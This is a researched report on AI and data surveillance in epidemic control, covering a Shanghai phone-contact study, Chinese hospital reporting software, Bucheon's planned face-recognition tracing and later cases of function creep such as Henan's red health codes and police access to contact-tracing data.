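Before COVID-19, researchers had rarely been able to study contacts between people on a large scale. *Next Generation Technology for Epidemic Prevention and Control* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2018) reviewed studies that used phones, radio tags and wearable sensors to record meetings between people, and found that most were small, including one that followed 36 phone users at Cambridge University. By contrast, *Machine learning based regional epidemic transmission risks precaution in digital society* (Shi, Qian and colleagues, 2022) used the records of 7,451,621 China Telecom customers in Shanghai from 22 January to 4 February 2020.

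The team treated two people as having met if their phones used the same base station in the same five-minute period. On average, a station covered 0.0669 square kilometres, the area of a circle with a radius of about 146 metres. The team counted only meetings with people in a high-risk group of 735,546: confirmed and suspected patients, other people in medical isolation, and everyone who had been to one of 48 cities with many infections.

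Each meeting then received a weight:

contact strength = number of shared five-minute periods × risk coefficient of the high-risk person.

The coefficient was the number of confirmed cases per resident in the worst-affected city the high-risk person had recently visited, divided by the same rate for Shanghai. Spending 30 minutes near a traveller from a city with ten times Shanghai's rate gives a contact strength of 6 × 10 = 60. Spending two hours near a person who has not left Shanghai gives 24 × 1 = 24, even if that person is a confirmed patient. A separate yes-or-no marker recorded contact with confirmed patients.

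The team trained a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, to sort people into three groups: those isolated after visiting an affected city, those isolated without such a visit, and everyone else in the high-risk group. Its inputs were the daily totals for each district, the marker and the product of the two. The examples came from the Shanghai disease-control centre's list of 22,501 people in isolation, 2,459 of whom the team could match to China Telecom customers.

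Only about one person in 300 in the high-risk group was on the list, so a program could be more than 99% accurate by predicting that nobody was. An ordinary network did almost that, identifying 1.89% of the isolated travellers and none of the isolated non-travellers. The team therefore increased the penalty for missing an isolated person. The version it chose identified 70.85% of the isolated travellers and 18.35% of the isolated non-travellers. Another version identified 31.19% of the non-travellers but only 65.33% of the travellers.

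So the network did worst with people infected, or at least exposed, inside Shanghai, whom a simple check of travel records would also have missed. The paper's results do not include how many people the network flagged wrongly, but its average scores suggest there were many. Across Shanghai, the average "risk", meaning the network's probability that a person belonged to one of the isolated groups, was 30.76% from travel and 7.9% from local contact, or 38.66% in total. That is more than a hundred times the 0.33% of the high-risk group whom the team had matched to the list. Part of the gap arises because the list covered only eight of the city's 16 districts, but most of it is probably a side effect of the heavier penalties. The scores might still rank districts sensibly, but they cannot be read as anyone's chance of being infected.

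A deeper problem is that the list records whom officials had isolated, not who had the virus. If officials isolated travellers from Wuhan more readily than their neighbours in Shanghai, a network trained on the list will learn the same pattern, much as the software in the invented example learned to favour the east.

Some of the network's success may also have come from recognising people who were already in isolation. The team notes that isolated people stayed together for medical observation, so their phones shared a base station for days and their contact strength kept rising. Jinshan, the district on the edge of the city where Shanghai's isolated patients received their care, had an above-average risk from local contact. A useful test would have used only records from before each person was isolated.

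The team calls this work an experiment and reports no use by a health authority. The paper appeared almost three years after the period it covers, and the data included less than a fifth of Shanghai's mobile phone users. The team accepts that the method would be much less useful in a large outbreak like Shanghai's in spring 2022. On privacy, the team recommends getting users' explicit consent, but it also treats contact-tracing apps' reliance on people's cooperation as a weakness.

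### Hospital software in 2026

By September 2026 China was using AI to pick out medical cases on a far larger scale. *数智疾控 翻开“十五五”新篇章* (Liu, 2026), a China Youth Daily report, describes software from the national disease-control agency that more than 50,000 medical institutions now use. The software connects to a hospital's record system, collects details of patients with symptoms such as fever, cough or diarrhoea, and uses AI to interpret their notes. When a patient seems to have an infectious disease that doctors must report, it prompts the doctor on screen. The doctor confirms the diagnosis, a second member of staff checks it, and the report goes to the local and national authorities.

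Sun Yang, the agency's deputy head, said that the time from diagnosis to report had fallen from 5.2 hours to 3.7. Human checks caught errors at one hospital in Zhejiang province, where a reviewer rejected some syphilis reports because the patients had tested positive in a screening test before surgery but lacked the second positive result that a diagnosis requires. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre paper *AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential* (2026) describes AI tools for summarising scattered outbreak reports as faster than manual review but not ready for real-world use without human oversight.

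Shanghai has used the hospital data since 2024 to look for pneumonia with no known cause, which is how both SARS and COVID-19 first appeared. Its software checks for more than 20 warning signs, including several cases in one household or workplace and a recent stay in an area with an outbreak. A program that compares addresses can detect clusters that no single doctor would notice, such as three members of a family going to three different hospitals in the same week. The software alerts the doctor and the disease-control authorities at the same time. Staff get a first laboratory result within 24 hours and finish their initial check in three days on average.

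Between October 2025 and September 2026 the system identified more than 220,000 cases of infectious pneumonia at over 400 institutions. It flagged about 1,700 of them, and investigators cleared all of those it flagged. This was about one case in 130, or roughly five a day for the whole city, which seems a manageable workload.

The result provides very little evidence about whether the system would catch a new disease. Its positive share was zero, but if there was no new disease in Shanghai that year, the share would have been zero however good the software was, even if the 1,700 records had been picked at random. Liu also does not mention anyone checking a sample of the about 218,000 cases that the system did not flag. The absence of a known outbreak suggests that the system missed nothing large, but a small cluster that died out by itself could have gone unnoticed.

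A better test would be to hide records from a real outbreak, such as those of the first COVID-19 patients in Wuhan, among ordinary pneumonia cases and see how many the software flags, and how early. Shanghai's published figures instead cover speed, with suspicious cases in 2024 taking an average of seven days from detection to closure, compared with 25 days for a bird flu incident in 2013. But ruling out a false alarm is naturally quicker than dealing with a bird flu outbreak.

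### Which records the newer systems use

The Shanghai system uses medical records, which include patients' home addresses and travel histories. Liu does not mention phone location or card payment data. Other Chinese systems use more sources. Zhejiang's platform, for example, combines hospital data with information from 11 departments and other sources, including trends in online medicine purchases. It holds 23 billion records, 5.9 billion of them from the hospital software.

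In Xiaoshan, a district of Hangzhou, parents of 260,000 pupils report absences through an app, and the local system looks for clusters of fever, coughs and diarrhoea. It also labels sick children "away from school" or "can return", based on the disease and the date it began. As with a health code, software decides who may go back, though the rule is much narrower and easier for a parent to understand. The district says the system prevents about 6,000 infections a year, but the figure would need a comparison with similar districts to be convincing.

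Medical records can also reveal some of a person's movements. In August 2026 a doctor at a small clinic in Hubei reported a patient with a fever and mosquito bites as a possible case of dengue or chikungunya, both carried by mosquitoes. Disease-control staff could see the patient's symptoms, test results and visits to other institutions, and they closed the case when a hospital diagnosed flu. They did not have to visit the patient or know where the patient had been between appointments.

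| System | Movement data | Payment or purchase data | Medical data | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiamen tracing system, 2020 | Public transport and ride-hailing | Medicine purchases (wanted) | Fever-clinic records | In use |
| Health codes, from 2020 | Cities visited, travel details | Possible, not confirmed | Lists of patients and contacts | In use during the pandemic |
| Shanghai phone study, 2020 data | Base station records | None | Isolation list | Research only |
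| Shanghai pneumonia system, 2026 | Only travel history in medical notes | None reported | Hospital records | In use |
| Zhejiang platform, 2026 | No phone tracking reported | Trends in online medicine purchases | Hospital and laboratory records | In use |

There is still a scientific case for adding location. Choo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing COVID-19 Screening Models With Epidemiological and Mobility Features*, conclude that combining symptoms with location and local epidemic data can help a model diagnose COVID-19 more accurately. This is unsurprising, since a cough is more likely to be COVID-19 where the disease is spreading. A health authority could get much of that benefit from the infection rate in the patient's home district, without tracking the patient's movements.

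In January 2026, Seungkwan Lim, the head of South Korea's KDCA, announced plans to use AI in disease control, according to Asia Business Daily's *[New Year's Address] Commissioner Seungkwan Lim of KDCA* (2026). That August, the South Korean company People and Technology (피플앤드테크놀러지) and its partner 디어소프트 were testing three AI tools as part of a public-sector AI project. The tools provide information about infectious diseases, assess risk and trace contacts, according to Edaily's *피플앤드테크놀러지, 감염병 대응 AI 3종 실증…평가시간 89% 단축* (2026).

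The company's main claim from the trial is that assessment takes 89% less time. As with the ten minutes claimed for EISS, the value of this depends on which steps the company timed, and faster assessments are not necessarily more accurate. It is unclear whether the contact-tracing tool uses phone or card records. If it does, its errors could send tracers after people who have never been near a patient. If it only sorts existing medical reports, errors would mostly affect the order in which staff read them.

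## 2021 and 2022: searching camera footage with face recognition

EISS automated much of the work on phone and card records, but its developers had left out cameras and face recognition, so South Korean investigators still reviewed footage manually. In late 2020 Bucheon, a city of more than 800,000 people on the outskirts of Seoul, applied for national funding to automate that work too.

### What investigators found by watching

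In the Bloomberg report *South Korea's elite contact tracers combine testing and investigative techniques*, Lee (2020) describes a chain of infections that began in the Itaewon clubs. A club visitor who worked as a private tutor infected a student, who infected a taxi driver singing in the next room of a karaoke venue. The driver also worked as a photographer and took pictures at a birthday party in a buffet restaurant. Investigators used surveillance footage and phone records to contact everyone who had been at the restaurant around that time. One woman infected there had worked for a day at a warehouse with about 4,000 employees. The authorities tested 9,000 people, and the warehouse outbreak ended at 152 cases.

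Tracers would have struggled to reconstruct this chain from interviews alone, because several of the people in it were strangers to one another. But the footage took a long time to review. Lee reports that tracers reviewed hundreds of hours of it, and that the KDCA's response teams usually had six to eight members. If a team of seven split 300 hours of footage and watched it at normal speed, each person would spend about 43 hours watching, a full working week.

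Footage can also reveal a meeting that the patient never noticed. *A New Era of Epidemiology* describes a 56-year-old man in China who tested positive on 4 February 2020. He had not travelled to an affected area and knew nobody who was infected. Video showed him at a market stall at 7:47 a.m. on 23 January, standing briefly beside a stranger who turned out to be a confirmed patient. Neither wore a mask. The video also led investigators to 19 of the man's own close contacts. Base station records could at best have placed the two men in the same neighbourhood, though even the video does not prove that he caught the virus at the stall.

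### Claims about face recognition in 2020

Some accounts say that South Korea was already using face recognition by then. *Indirect implications of COVID-19 prevention strategies on non-communicable diseases*, a medical paper, says it helped the government identify people whom patients had met. This is probably wrong, because the paper makes the claim in passing and the same passage mistakenly says that an earlier SARS outbreak prepared the country's laws, although MERS led to the 2015 amendment. *Effective Control of COVID-19 in South Korea* lists camera recordings among the records that tracers reviewed but does not mention face recognition.

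Bucheon's own application is better evidence that tracers did not yet have face recognition software. The city's mayor, Jang Deog-cheon, argued in late 2020 that a single piece of footage sometimes took hours to analyse and that recognition software would do it in an instant, which would have been an odd argument if tracers already had the software. A police station or a building owner may have tried it somewhere, but it was not part of the national tracing routine.

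### The plan for Bucheon

Most of what is known about the project comes from a 110-page business plan that the city sent to the Ministry of Science and ICT. An opposition lawmaker gave the plan to Reuters, and *South Korea to test AI-powered facial recognition to track COVID-19 cases* (Cha, 2021) described it a few weeks before the intended launch. All the figures in the table therefore date from before the launch, and those for the new system show only what was planned.

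| Item | Figure given before launch |
|---|---|
| Cameras | More than 10,820 |
| National funding | 1.6 billion won (about US$1.36 million) |
| City funding | 500 million won |
| Users | About ten staff at one public health centre |
| Tracing by hand | 30 to 60 minutes for one person |
| Tracing with the system | 5 to 10 minutes for up to ten people at once |
| Start | January 2022 |

The total budget comes to about 194,000 won (US$165) per camera, far too little to buy and install new ones, so the city must have meant to analyse pictures from cameras it already had. Fennell (2021), in *Korea's Biometric Data Dilemma*, puts the number of government cameras in South Korea at over 1.3 million, up from 565,723 in 2013. Almost half were for protecting property and preventing fires, and about 45% were for preventing crime.

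Tracing ten people by hand would take five to ten hours at the plan's rate, so the promised saving was large. Hackaday's *Facial Recognition for COVID-19 Tracking in Seoul* (2021), a technology blog post, gives the time as "less than a minute" per patient. That figure seems to come from dividing the plan's time for ten patients by ten, so a tracer with only one patient might still wait five minutes. It is also unclear whether the plan's figure included time for a tracer to check the software's matches.

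The system was meant to trace the patient's route, find people who had been close to the patient, and check whether the patient had worn a mask. Video suits the last two tasks better than phone location does. Biometric Update's *South Korean face biometrics data-sharing scandal gets worse*, which summarises an investigation by the newspaper Hankyoreh, reports that the nearby city of Ansan planned a similar system. Its software would recognise faces, masks and gait (the way a person walks).

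### How software follows a person between cameras

Cha's report does not name Bucheon's algorithms. In a typical video search system, a detector finds the people in each frame. A neural network then turns each picture of a face or whole body into an embedding, which is a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. Developers train the network to produce more similar lists for pictures of the same person than for pictures of different people.

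The software also needs an embedding of the patient. It can make one from a photograph, or from a frame in which a tracer has already recognised the patient, for example at a till at the minute the patient paid by card. It compares this embedding with those of the people in the footage, scores each pair for similarity and reports the pairs above a threshold.

Suppose the scores run from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.7. A clear picture of the patient scores 0.85, a picture of the patient looking down scores 0.6, and a stranger with similar features scores 0.72. The software reports the clear picture and the stranger but misses the patient looking down. Because the stranger scores higher than the patient looking down, no threshold can include both pictures of the patient and exclude the stranger. Raising it to 0.8 removes the stranger but still misses the patient looking down, while lowering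 it to 0.55 finds both pictures of the patient but keeps the stranger and probably adds other strangers.

The software then links the matches in order of time and can reject impossibly fast journeys, as EISS did with phone records. This check is less effective against mistaken faces, because errors in phone records tend to be isolated jumps, whereas a lookalike who walks past five cameras produces five false matches that form a believable route.

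A tracer should therefore confirm or reject each match by looking at the pictures. This is difficult because the software chose the pictures for their resemblance to the patient. A tracer who expects the patient to be there may also accept a doubtful match, the confirmation bias that the KDCA's epidemiologists had warned about in early 2020.

Masks make the task even harder by hiding the nose and mouth. Hackaday doubted that the software would work well on people wearing them. A reader replied that the Japanese company NEC claimed its software could verify masked faces with more than 99.9% accuracy. But verification usually compares one person facing a camera with one stored picture, while a street search compares the patient with everyone who passes, often filmed from above and at a distance. With so many comparisons, even a very low error rate can produce many mistakes.

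### How phone and card records reduce false matches

If the software makes one false match in every 10,000 comparisons, a search through 100,000 faces for one patient will produce about 10 false matches. If phone and card records narrow the search to the places and hours where the patient probably was, and only 1,000 faces remain, about one search in ten will produce a false match.

Suppose also that the patient appears five times in the footage, always within the narrower search, and that the software finds four of these appearances:

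| | Whole area | Places and times from phone and card records |
|---|---|---|
| Faces compared | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct matches | 4 | 4 |
| Expected false matches | 10 | 0.1 |
| Share of matches that are correct | 29% | 98% |

The software is equally good in both columns. The results improve only because it has fewer chances to be wrong.

Cameras across a whole city would record far more than 100,000 faces. If each of Bucheon's cameras recorded 1,000 passers-by a day, there would be 10.8 million daily sightings, and one search through them would produce over a thousand false matches. Ten staff could not check that many for each patient, so at this error rate the system would have been usable only with a narrower search.

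Data fusion thus reduces both the errors and the amount of footage to search, which also protects passers-by. However, the authorities must first open the patient's phone and card records. In South Korea they were already doing this for almost every confirmed patient, so the extra intrusion would have been small. It would be much larger in a country that had relied on interviews. The narrower search also has the same gaps as the records, so it would miss a patient who left their phone at home and paid for lunch in cash.

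### When a patient refuses

A Bucheon official told Cha that face recognition required a patient's consent, but that the system could still use silhouette and clothes to track patients who refused.

It is somewhat unclear whether the law required consent. According to Hackaday, South Korean privacy law requires consent for collecting and storing biometric data (body measurements that can identify someone), but makes exceptions for purposes such as disease control. The KDCA told Cha that the technology was lawful within the limits of the Infectious Disease Act. If the exception covered the project, the city may not have needed consent. In any case, the Act's decree already let tracers obtain camera images without asking the patient.

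Refusal would still have had some value. A face embedding may identify a person for years, while a description of a grey coat and blue trousers stops working when the person changes clothes, so a tracer searching by clothing would need a new starting picture for each day of the search.

Clothes are also less distinctive than faces, particularly in winter, when many people wear similar dark coats, or near a school with a uniform. If matching by clothes produced one false match in 500 comparisons, a search among 1,000 people would produce two false matches, compared with 0.1 for faces in the earlier example. A patient who refused would then be more likely to be assigned someone else's route. Strangers would also be at greater risk, because tracers might look for contacts in places where only someone in similar clothes had been.

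The rule covered the confirmed patient, but the cameras recorded everyone on the street, and the system was also supposed to find the patient's contacts. Nobody would have asked these other people for their consent.

### What blurring hides

In response to worries about bystanders, the city said the system placed a mosaic over the face of anyone who was not a subject of the search. This would have stopped staff from browsing the footage to see which of their neighbours had been out together.

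The mosaic would not have stopped the software from processing those neighbours' faces. The software must detect a face before it can blur it, and must turn the face into numbers and compare them with the patient's before it can decide that the face belongs to someone else. Once the system identifies someone as a close contact, at least part of the mosaic has to be removed so that tracers can work out who the person is. Because the footage does not supply a name, they would then have to check card payments or entry logs, or ask staff at the place concerned.

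For bystanders, it matters more whether the software keeps their embeddings after the search. It could analyse a limited piece of footage on request and delete the embeddings immediately, or process all the footage in advance and keep a searchable index of everyone the cameras had recorded.

In 14 days, the period that an EISS request could cover, 10,820 cameras would record about 3.6 million hours of video. No city computer could analyse all of that from scratch in the ten minutes promised in the plan. The system would have to either search only a small selection of cameras and hours or use an index made beforehand. An index would have been far more intrusive, but Cha's report does not say which method the city intended.

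### The city's defence and its critics

Tracers often worked 24-hour shifts, and Bucheon presented the system mainly as a way to relieve them. In its plan, the city added that tracing relied heavily on patients' accounts, which were not always truthful. The official who spoke to Cha saw no privacy issue because staff would trace confirmed patients within the rules of the Infectious Disease Act. The Ministry of Science and ICT called the project a way to digitise manual work and said it had no current plans to extend it nationwide.

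The argument about workload is strong where tracers were going to watch the footage anyway. Software that took them straight to the relevant minute might even have shown them fewer strangers. But faster searches are also easier to run more often. When each patient takes an hour, staff have to decide which patients justify the effort, and a system that handles ten people in ten minutes removes that limit.

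Park Dae-chul, the lawmaker from the opposition People Power Party who gave Reuters the plan, called it "a neo-totalitarian idea" and objected to the authorities using taxpayers' money to monitor people by camera without the public's consent. His wording is exaggerated for a pilot in one health centre, and South Korea was already tracing patients without their consent. But his objection is stronger for bystanders, because the 2015 amendment did not obviously cover using face recognition on them.

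Rights advocates also feared, with some reason, that the government would keep the data and use it after the pandemic. According to Biometric Update, an unnamed official told the Hankyoreh that the systems might be used for other purposes. That is hard to reconcile with the city's assurance that tracing law would limit their use.

A separate scandal had made such assurances harder to believe. The Ministry of Justice had given companies facial images from Incheon Airport to develop AI that could identify travellers. Fennell reports that it handed over about 170 million photographs, along with each traveller's nationality, sex and age. *When Officials Share Personal Data* gives figures of 57.6 million for Korean citizens and 120 million for foreigners. South Korea has about 51 million people, so the figure for citizens must count records, with frequent travellers appearing several times. The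 ministry argued that it did not need consent because the new use was related to the reason for collecting the data.

Biometric Update reports that MINBYUN, a lawyers' association, and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, a civic group, demanded a halt and a meeting with the head of the Ministry of Justice. Their main target was probably the airport project, since Bucheon's money came from a different ministry. The article conflates the two projects, and it does not show that Bucheon trained its software on airport photographs. In *Insights from the Incheon Airport Case in South Korea*, Lee, Kim and Park ask whether a public benefit can justify breaking the rules on personal data in policing, and both projects raised the same question. They weigh the benefits of face recognition and also propose safeguards.

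Bucheon's plan was unusual in using face recognition to reconstruct a patient's past contacts. The Week's *A city in South Korea will test facial recognition technology* mentions that Moscow had used it to check on people in quarantine. That is a simpler task because the authorities already know whom they are looking for. The OECD's *Facial Recognition Surveillance Raises Rights Concerns in Chinese City During COVID-19* (2021), an AI-generated summary of news coverage, reports that the Chinese border city of Ruili linked face recognition to residents' health codes in July 2021.

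### No record of a launch

There appears to be no readily available public record, in Korean or English, that the Bucheon system ever went into operation. It also appears that no one has published how many patients it traced, how accurate it was or how the project ended. The same is true of Ansan.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 276* describes the system as "deployed" and dates the incident to 1 January 2022. But the only report attached to the entry is Cha's article of 13 December 2021, which says the system was due to start the following month. Fennell and Hackaday, also writing in December 2021, both describe the project as still to come.

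The city may still have run the system, since a pilot with ten users could have gone on for months without national coverage. But it would soon have become less useful. In February 2022, as the Omicron variant spread, South Korea began asking patients to enter their own contacts in an online form, which left much less detailed tracing for software to speed up.

The city could have measured the system's accuracy in a small trial before using it on patients. It could have asked 50 volunteers to walk known routes, some in masks, and counted how many of their appearances the software found and how many strangers it mistook for them. Searching once by face and once by clothes would also have shown how much less accurate the system was when a patient refused face recognition. Without such figures, there is no public evidence that the system would make tracing more accurate, and the promised speed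 was only an estimate.

### From patients to missing people

South Korean cities have since used the same technique to find missing people, particularly children and people with dementia. In 2024 Jungnang, a district of Seoul with 4,512 cameras, was awarded 200 million won to build such a system, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Jungnang-gu Selected for Seoul AI CCTV-Based High-Speed Search System Project*. Staff enter a photograph and a physical description, and the software looks for the person's route. Bucheon would have needed much the same inputs to trace a patient, including one who had refused face recognition.

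Missing-person searches have two advantages over contact tracing. The person may be in danger, so finding the right street quickly matters more than reconstructing two weeks of movements. Mistakes are also found sooner, because an officer who reaches the wrong person can usually tell at once. In contact tracing, a false match in footage from days earlier might send a stranger into quarantine, and nobody could check in person who had been there. But missing-person searches still require the software to process everyone else who walked past the cameras.

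Published evidence of success consists mostly of single cases. Edaily's *안양시의 AI 추적 시스템, 실종 치매노인을 가족 품으로* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the city of Anyang used its AI route-tracking system, AIID, to find a missing elderly person with dementia in about 4 hours and 20 minutes. One case cannot show how long the search would have taken without the software, or how often the software fails. Smart City Korea's *IFEZ, next year's goal of completion IFEZ Smart City base service* (2023) promotes a face-recognition service in Incheon with a story, which it says is imaginary, about two children whose parents find them through the city's cameras.

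Cities have also used such systems to look for suspects. In 2022 the company Zebra & Sequence installed a trial system at an Incheon subway station to recognise and follow suspects, adapting its technology for finding missing people, according to Money Today's *Zebra & Sequence installed 'Face Recognition System' at Incheon National University Station* (2022). Edaily says that Anyang's camera centre had helped to catch criminals before it found the missing person. Switching between the two uses takes little technical work, since the operator only has to supply a different photograph.

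Bucheon is now returning to automated search. Edaily's *AI 에이전트로 실종자 찾는다…KISA·부천시 맞손* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the city signed an agreement with the Korea Internet & Security Agency and other bodies to build a system for finding missing people. An AI agent, software that can carry out several steps of a task by itself, will analyse the missing person's behaviour and route and pass the results to a police search. This may mean that the city never had a working tracing system it could adapt, or that it had abandoned one, but the announcement doesn't make clear which.

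### Cameras that look for events

Unlike the system planned in Bucheon, most of the newer camera programmes watch for events, such as a fall or a fire, and alert an operator without necessarily identifying anyone. Smart City Korea's *지능형 선별 관제 시스템* (2023), a government brochure on this "selective monitoring", says that one operator can properly watch about 50 cameras. Seoul announced plans to convert about 160,000 cameras to AI by 2026. Watching them all at that rate would take 3,200 operators at any one time, which helps explain why the city wanted software to choose what they look at.

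The brochure also says that the software detects incidents up to 600 times faster than people. An operator's screen normally rotates between cameras, so the comparison may include the wait for the right one to appear. If an operator noticed a fall after ten minutes and the software detected it after one second, the ratio would be 600. Even if that figure is correct for one incident, it doesn't show how many falls the software misses.

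By February 2026 Seoul was spending 27.1 billion won to add generative AI to its camera network, according to OECD's *Seoul Deploys Generative AI CCTV to Enhance Urban Safety*, another AI-generated summary of news coverage. The budget is about 13 times Bucheon's in 2021. A generative model can use the whole scene, which should help it distinguish a person who has collapsed from one who has sat down to rest. The summary reports that the system produces far fewer false alarms and has detected a fallen person and possible fires, but it gives no error rate.

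Bucheon also adopted selective monitoring. In 2024 it spent more than 1.7 billion won on new and replacement security cameras and installed some of the new ones at hiking trail entrances, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Smart City' Bucheon... Strengthening Safety Network with Intelligent CCTV*. The national government encourages such work. 김 (2026), in *동두천시, AI CCTV로 사회적 약자 보호…지방정부 통합관제 '대상'*, reports that the city of Dongducheon won the top prize at an interior ministry event in September 2026 for using AI cameras to protect vulnerable people. The ministry is also developing a model to prevent child abductions, according to Seoul Shinmun's *침수 위험·유괴 의심 상황, AI가 실시간 대응 나선다* (2026), which also describes software that estimates flooding from camera images.

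Software can detect a flood without identifying anyone, but to detect an abduction it has to classify an adult walking with a child as suspicious or not, and a mistake could lead the police to stop a parent. If the operator then wants to know where the two went, the system has to track them from camera to camera, which raises all the problems of the Bucheon plan.

Local governments still set most of the rules for these cameras, which they install under their own ordinances. Financial News' *Korean-style surveillance society?* (2025) counts more than 380,000 cameras in smart-city networks nationwide, which had cost 3.5 trillion won. Experts quoted in the report say clear guidelines are urgently needed.

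## 2021 to 2026: deletion, police access and other uses of the data

Function creep is the use of data or a system for purposes other than the one that justified it. It can happen in three ways. An agency can keep data after the original purpose has ended. Another agency, usually the police, can ask for the data while the health authorities still hold it. Or a government can keep the system, or the legal power behind it, and use it for a new task that doesn't involve pandemic data.

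Police access to stored records and officials' misuse of health codes need different remedies, though critics often treat them as one problem. Deleting old records prevents the police from requesting them later, but it doesn't stop an official from turning someone's health code red.

### Red codes for bank customers

In April 2022 several rural banks in Henan, a province in central China, closed their online services, and customers lost access to about 40 billion yuan. In June some of them travelled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to protest. *Police Seize on COVID-19 Tech To Expand Global Surveillance* (2022), an Associated Press investigation, includes the account of one of them, Xu Zhihao. Xu had tested negative at home in Tianjin and had obtained a Henan health code. When he scanned the QR code at Zhengzhou station, his health code turned red, and police took him to a basement to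 quarantine with three other people who had also come to get their money back.

Customers complained online and to journalists, and the city's disciplinary authorities opened an inquiry. China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* reports the inquiry's findings. Officials had given red codes to 1,317 customers. Of these, 446 had arrived in Henan and scanned a venue's code, and 871 were outside the province. Feng Xianbin, who ran a department of the city's epidemic control centre, made the decision with a deputy, Zhang Linlin. Two other officials and a manager at the company Zhengzhou Big Data Development carried it out by setting the customers' codes to turn red when scanned in Henan.

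Feng lost his Party and government posts, Zhang received a serious warning and a demotion, and the other three received demerits. All five penalties were disciplinary, and China Daily mentions no criminal charges.

There is no sign that the officials needed old contact-tracing data to misuse the tool. Someone had to enter the identities of bank customers, so information moved into the health system rather than out of it. Deleting every COVID-19 record in Henan the day before would not have prevented this misuse.

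The scheme came to light because so many people who used the same bank and had tested negative could compare their experiences. According to Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022), more depositors reported red codes in early July, and many said the codes turned green as soon as they called a city hotline. Calling a hotline would not undo a real exposure to infection, so the cause was probably administrative, although a setting left over from June would also explain it.

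Misuse against one person is much harder to prove. Yang Jiahao, a former wealth manager in Guangzhou, told the Associated Press that his code turned red in September 2022, just before a planned trip to Beijing to complain to the central government. That morning, the health authorities had reported a case less than a kilometre from where he had eaten the night before, which under the city's rules should have turned his code yellow, not red. Yang may well be right that officials wanted to stop the trip, but since there was a case nearby, the red code could also have been an ordinary mistake.

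### Tools that were there before the pandemic

The Associated Press also examined Israel, India, Australia and the United States, and its cases differ more than the article's headline implies.

In May 2021, during clashes at the Al-Aqsa Mosque compound in Jerusalem, the Shin Bet used its phone-tracking technology to send people a text that began "You have been spotted as having participated in acts of violence". Civil rights lawyers estimate that hundreds received it. Several recipients, including Majd Ramlawi, who served coffee nearby, said they only lived or worked in the area. When the Association for Civil Rights in Israel sued, the Shin Bet replied that there had been "a clear security need" but that it had learned lessons. In February 2022 the attorney general upheld the use of the technology but acknowledged that some messages had reached the wrong people. By December the Supreme Court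 was reviewing the matter.

The Shin Bet had long used the Tool against suspected militants before using it to trace COVID-19 cases, so the Associated Press gets the history partly backwards when it presents its use in May 2021 as contact-tracing technology turned to an unrelated purpose. Nothing in the report shows that the service used patients' records or lists of contacts that month. The practice of texting large numbers of people based on a location match may have carried over from the pandemic, along with the familiar error of including people who were merely nearby.

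Israel's July 2020 law required the Shin Bet to store its COVID-19 data separately and delete them after a set period. Late that year, Arab News reported that the State Comptroller had found that the Shin Bet had failed to delete some of the data. But the Shin Bet could have sent the Al-Aqsa texts even if it had deleted all the data on time.

Police in Hyderabad, India, already had face-recognition software when they began photographing people without masks during the pandemic in order to fine them. During a surge in 2021, officers stopped S Q Masood, an activist, and photographed him with his mask on after he refused to remove it. Masood sued to find out why. The police denied scanning the picture against any database and said they used face recognition only to investigate crimes. But officers showed reporters an app that compares a photograph taken in the street with a database of criminals.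 It has not been proved that photographs of mask offenders were added to police files.

Police in Western Australia used contact-tracing data in a murder investigation. After Nick Martin, the head of a biker gang, was shot dead at a Perth speedway in December 2020, they obtained the names, phone numbers and arrival times of 2,439 people who had checked in to the race by QR code. The state's premier had promised that only contact tracers would have access to the data. Police solved the murder by other means, including footprints, phone tracking and a confession. Police in Queensland and Victoria also sought check-in data, and lawmakers in both states later tightened the rules.

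Australian intelligence agencies also collected data from the national COVIDSafe app "incidentally". An official inspector reported in November 2020 that there was no evidence anyone had decrypted or used it. This failure to keep data separate was less serious than the Perth request.

The American documents mostly concern plans. Federal officials considered adding identifiable records on mental health and substance use to a pandemic data platform built under contracts with Palantir. A spokesman for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which now manages the platform, said the agency uses no such individual-level information there.

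China's local systems could last longer. In February 2022, police in Heilongjiang province sought an upgrade to their health code that would let them search anyone's PCR test results, nationwide and in real time. The procurement documents are good evidence of what the police wanted to connect, but not of what officers later searched for.

### Singapore's one request

Singapore's TraceTogether app and token used Bluetooth to record which other users had been nearby, and the country's SafeEntry system logged visits to premises. Neither system used phone-network or card records, but the government's handling of police access to the data is unusually well documented.

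In January 2021 it emerged in parliament that the police had used TraceTogether data in a murder case, according to The Star's *Singapore used contact tracing data in case involving murder* (2021). They had relied on the Criminal Procedure Code, which gives them a general power to demand data. The leader of the opposition, Singh, criticises the government in the speech *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures)(Amendment) Bill on Investigatory Exceptions to TraceTogether* (2021) for not realising that this power covered the app.

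Tan (2021), a minister of state for home affairs, told parliament in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* that the police had asked for the data once, over a killing in May 2020, and obtained nothing useful because the suspect had not installed the app. Criminals who expect the police to check the data can choose not to install such an app, which suggests that the records will tend to reveal more about witnesses and bystanders than about suspects.

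The government then rushed through a law restricting the data to contact tracing and to seven categories of serious offence. *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, 2021) lists these offences, which include terrorism, killing, kidnapping, rape and drug offences punishable with death. An official who used the data for anything else could be fined S$20,000, imprisoned for two years or both. Tan added that only officers of inspector rank or above could request the data and that the Criminal Investigation Department had to approve each request. The law took effect on 1 March 2021. When a member of parliament later asked whether police had accessed tracing data between February and August, the Ministry of Home Affairs (2021) said they had not.

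In a letter to the UN's expert on privacy, Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021) denied that the law was "function creep", arguing that it restricted a power the police already had. That is a fair description, but the 2020 request was function creep in the ordinary sense, since people had joined the programme to help trace infections. The law made further requests less likely but did not rule them out.

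### South Korea's records

In June 2020 the South Korean government acknowledged that it was permanently keeping personal data on patients from the 2015 MERS outbreak, according to WESA's *South Korea Holds Onto Patient Data From Prior Coronavirus, Worrying Privacy Groups*. The country's general privacy law requires deletion without delay after use. The government cited public demand for follow-up of patients' complications, which is a good reason to keep medical files but hardly justifies keeping lists of the restaurants where patients ate.

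No public record appears to give a deletion date for the EISS data. The Infectious Disease Act requires data to be destroyed "without delay", but only once the work is done, and nobody seems to have announced when the COVID-19 work ended.

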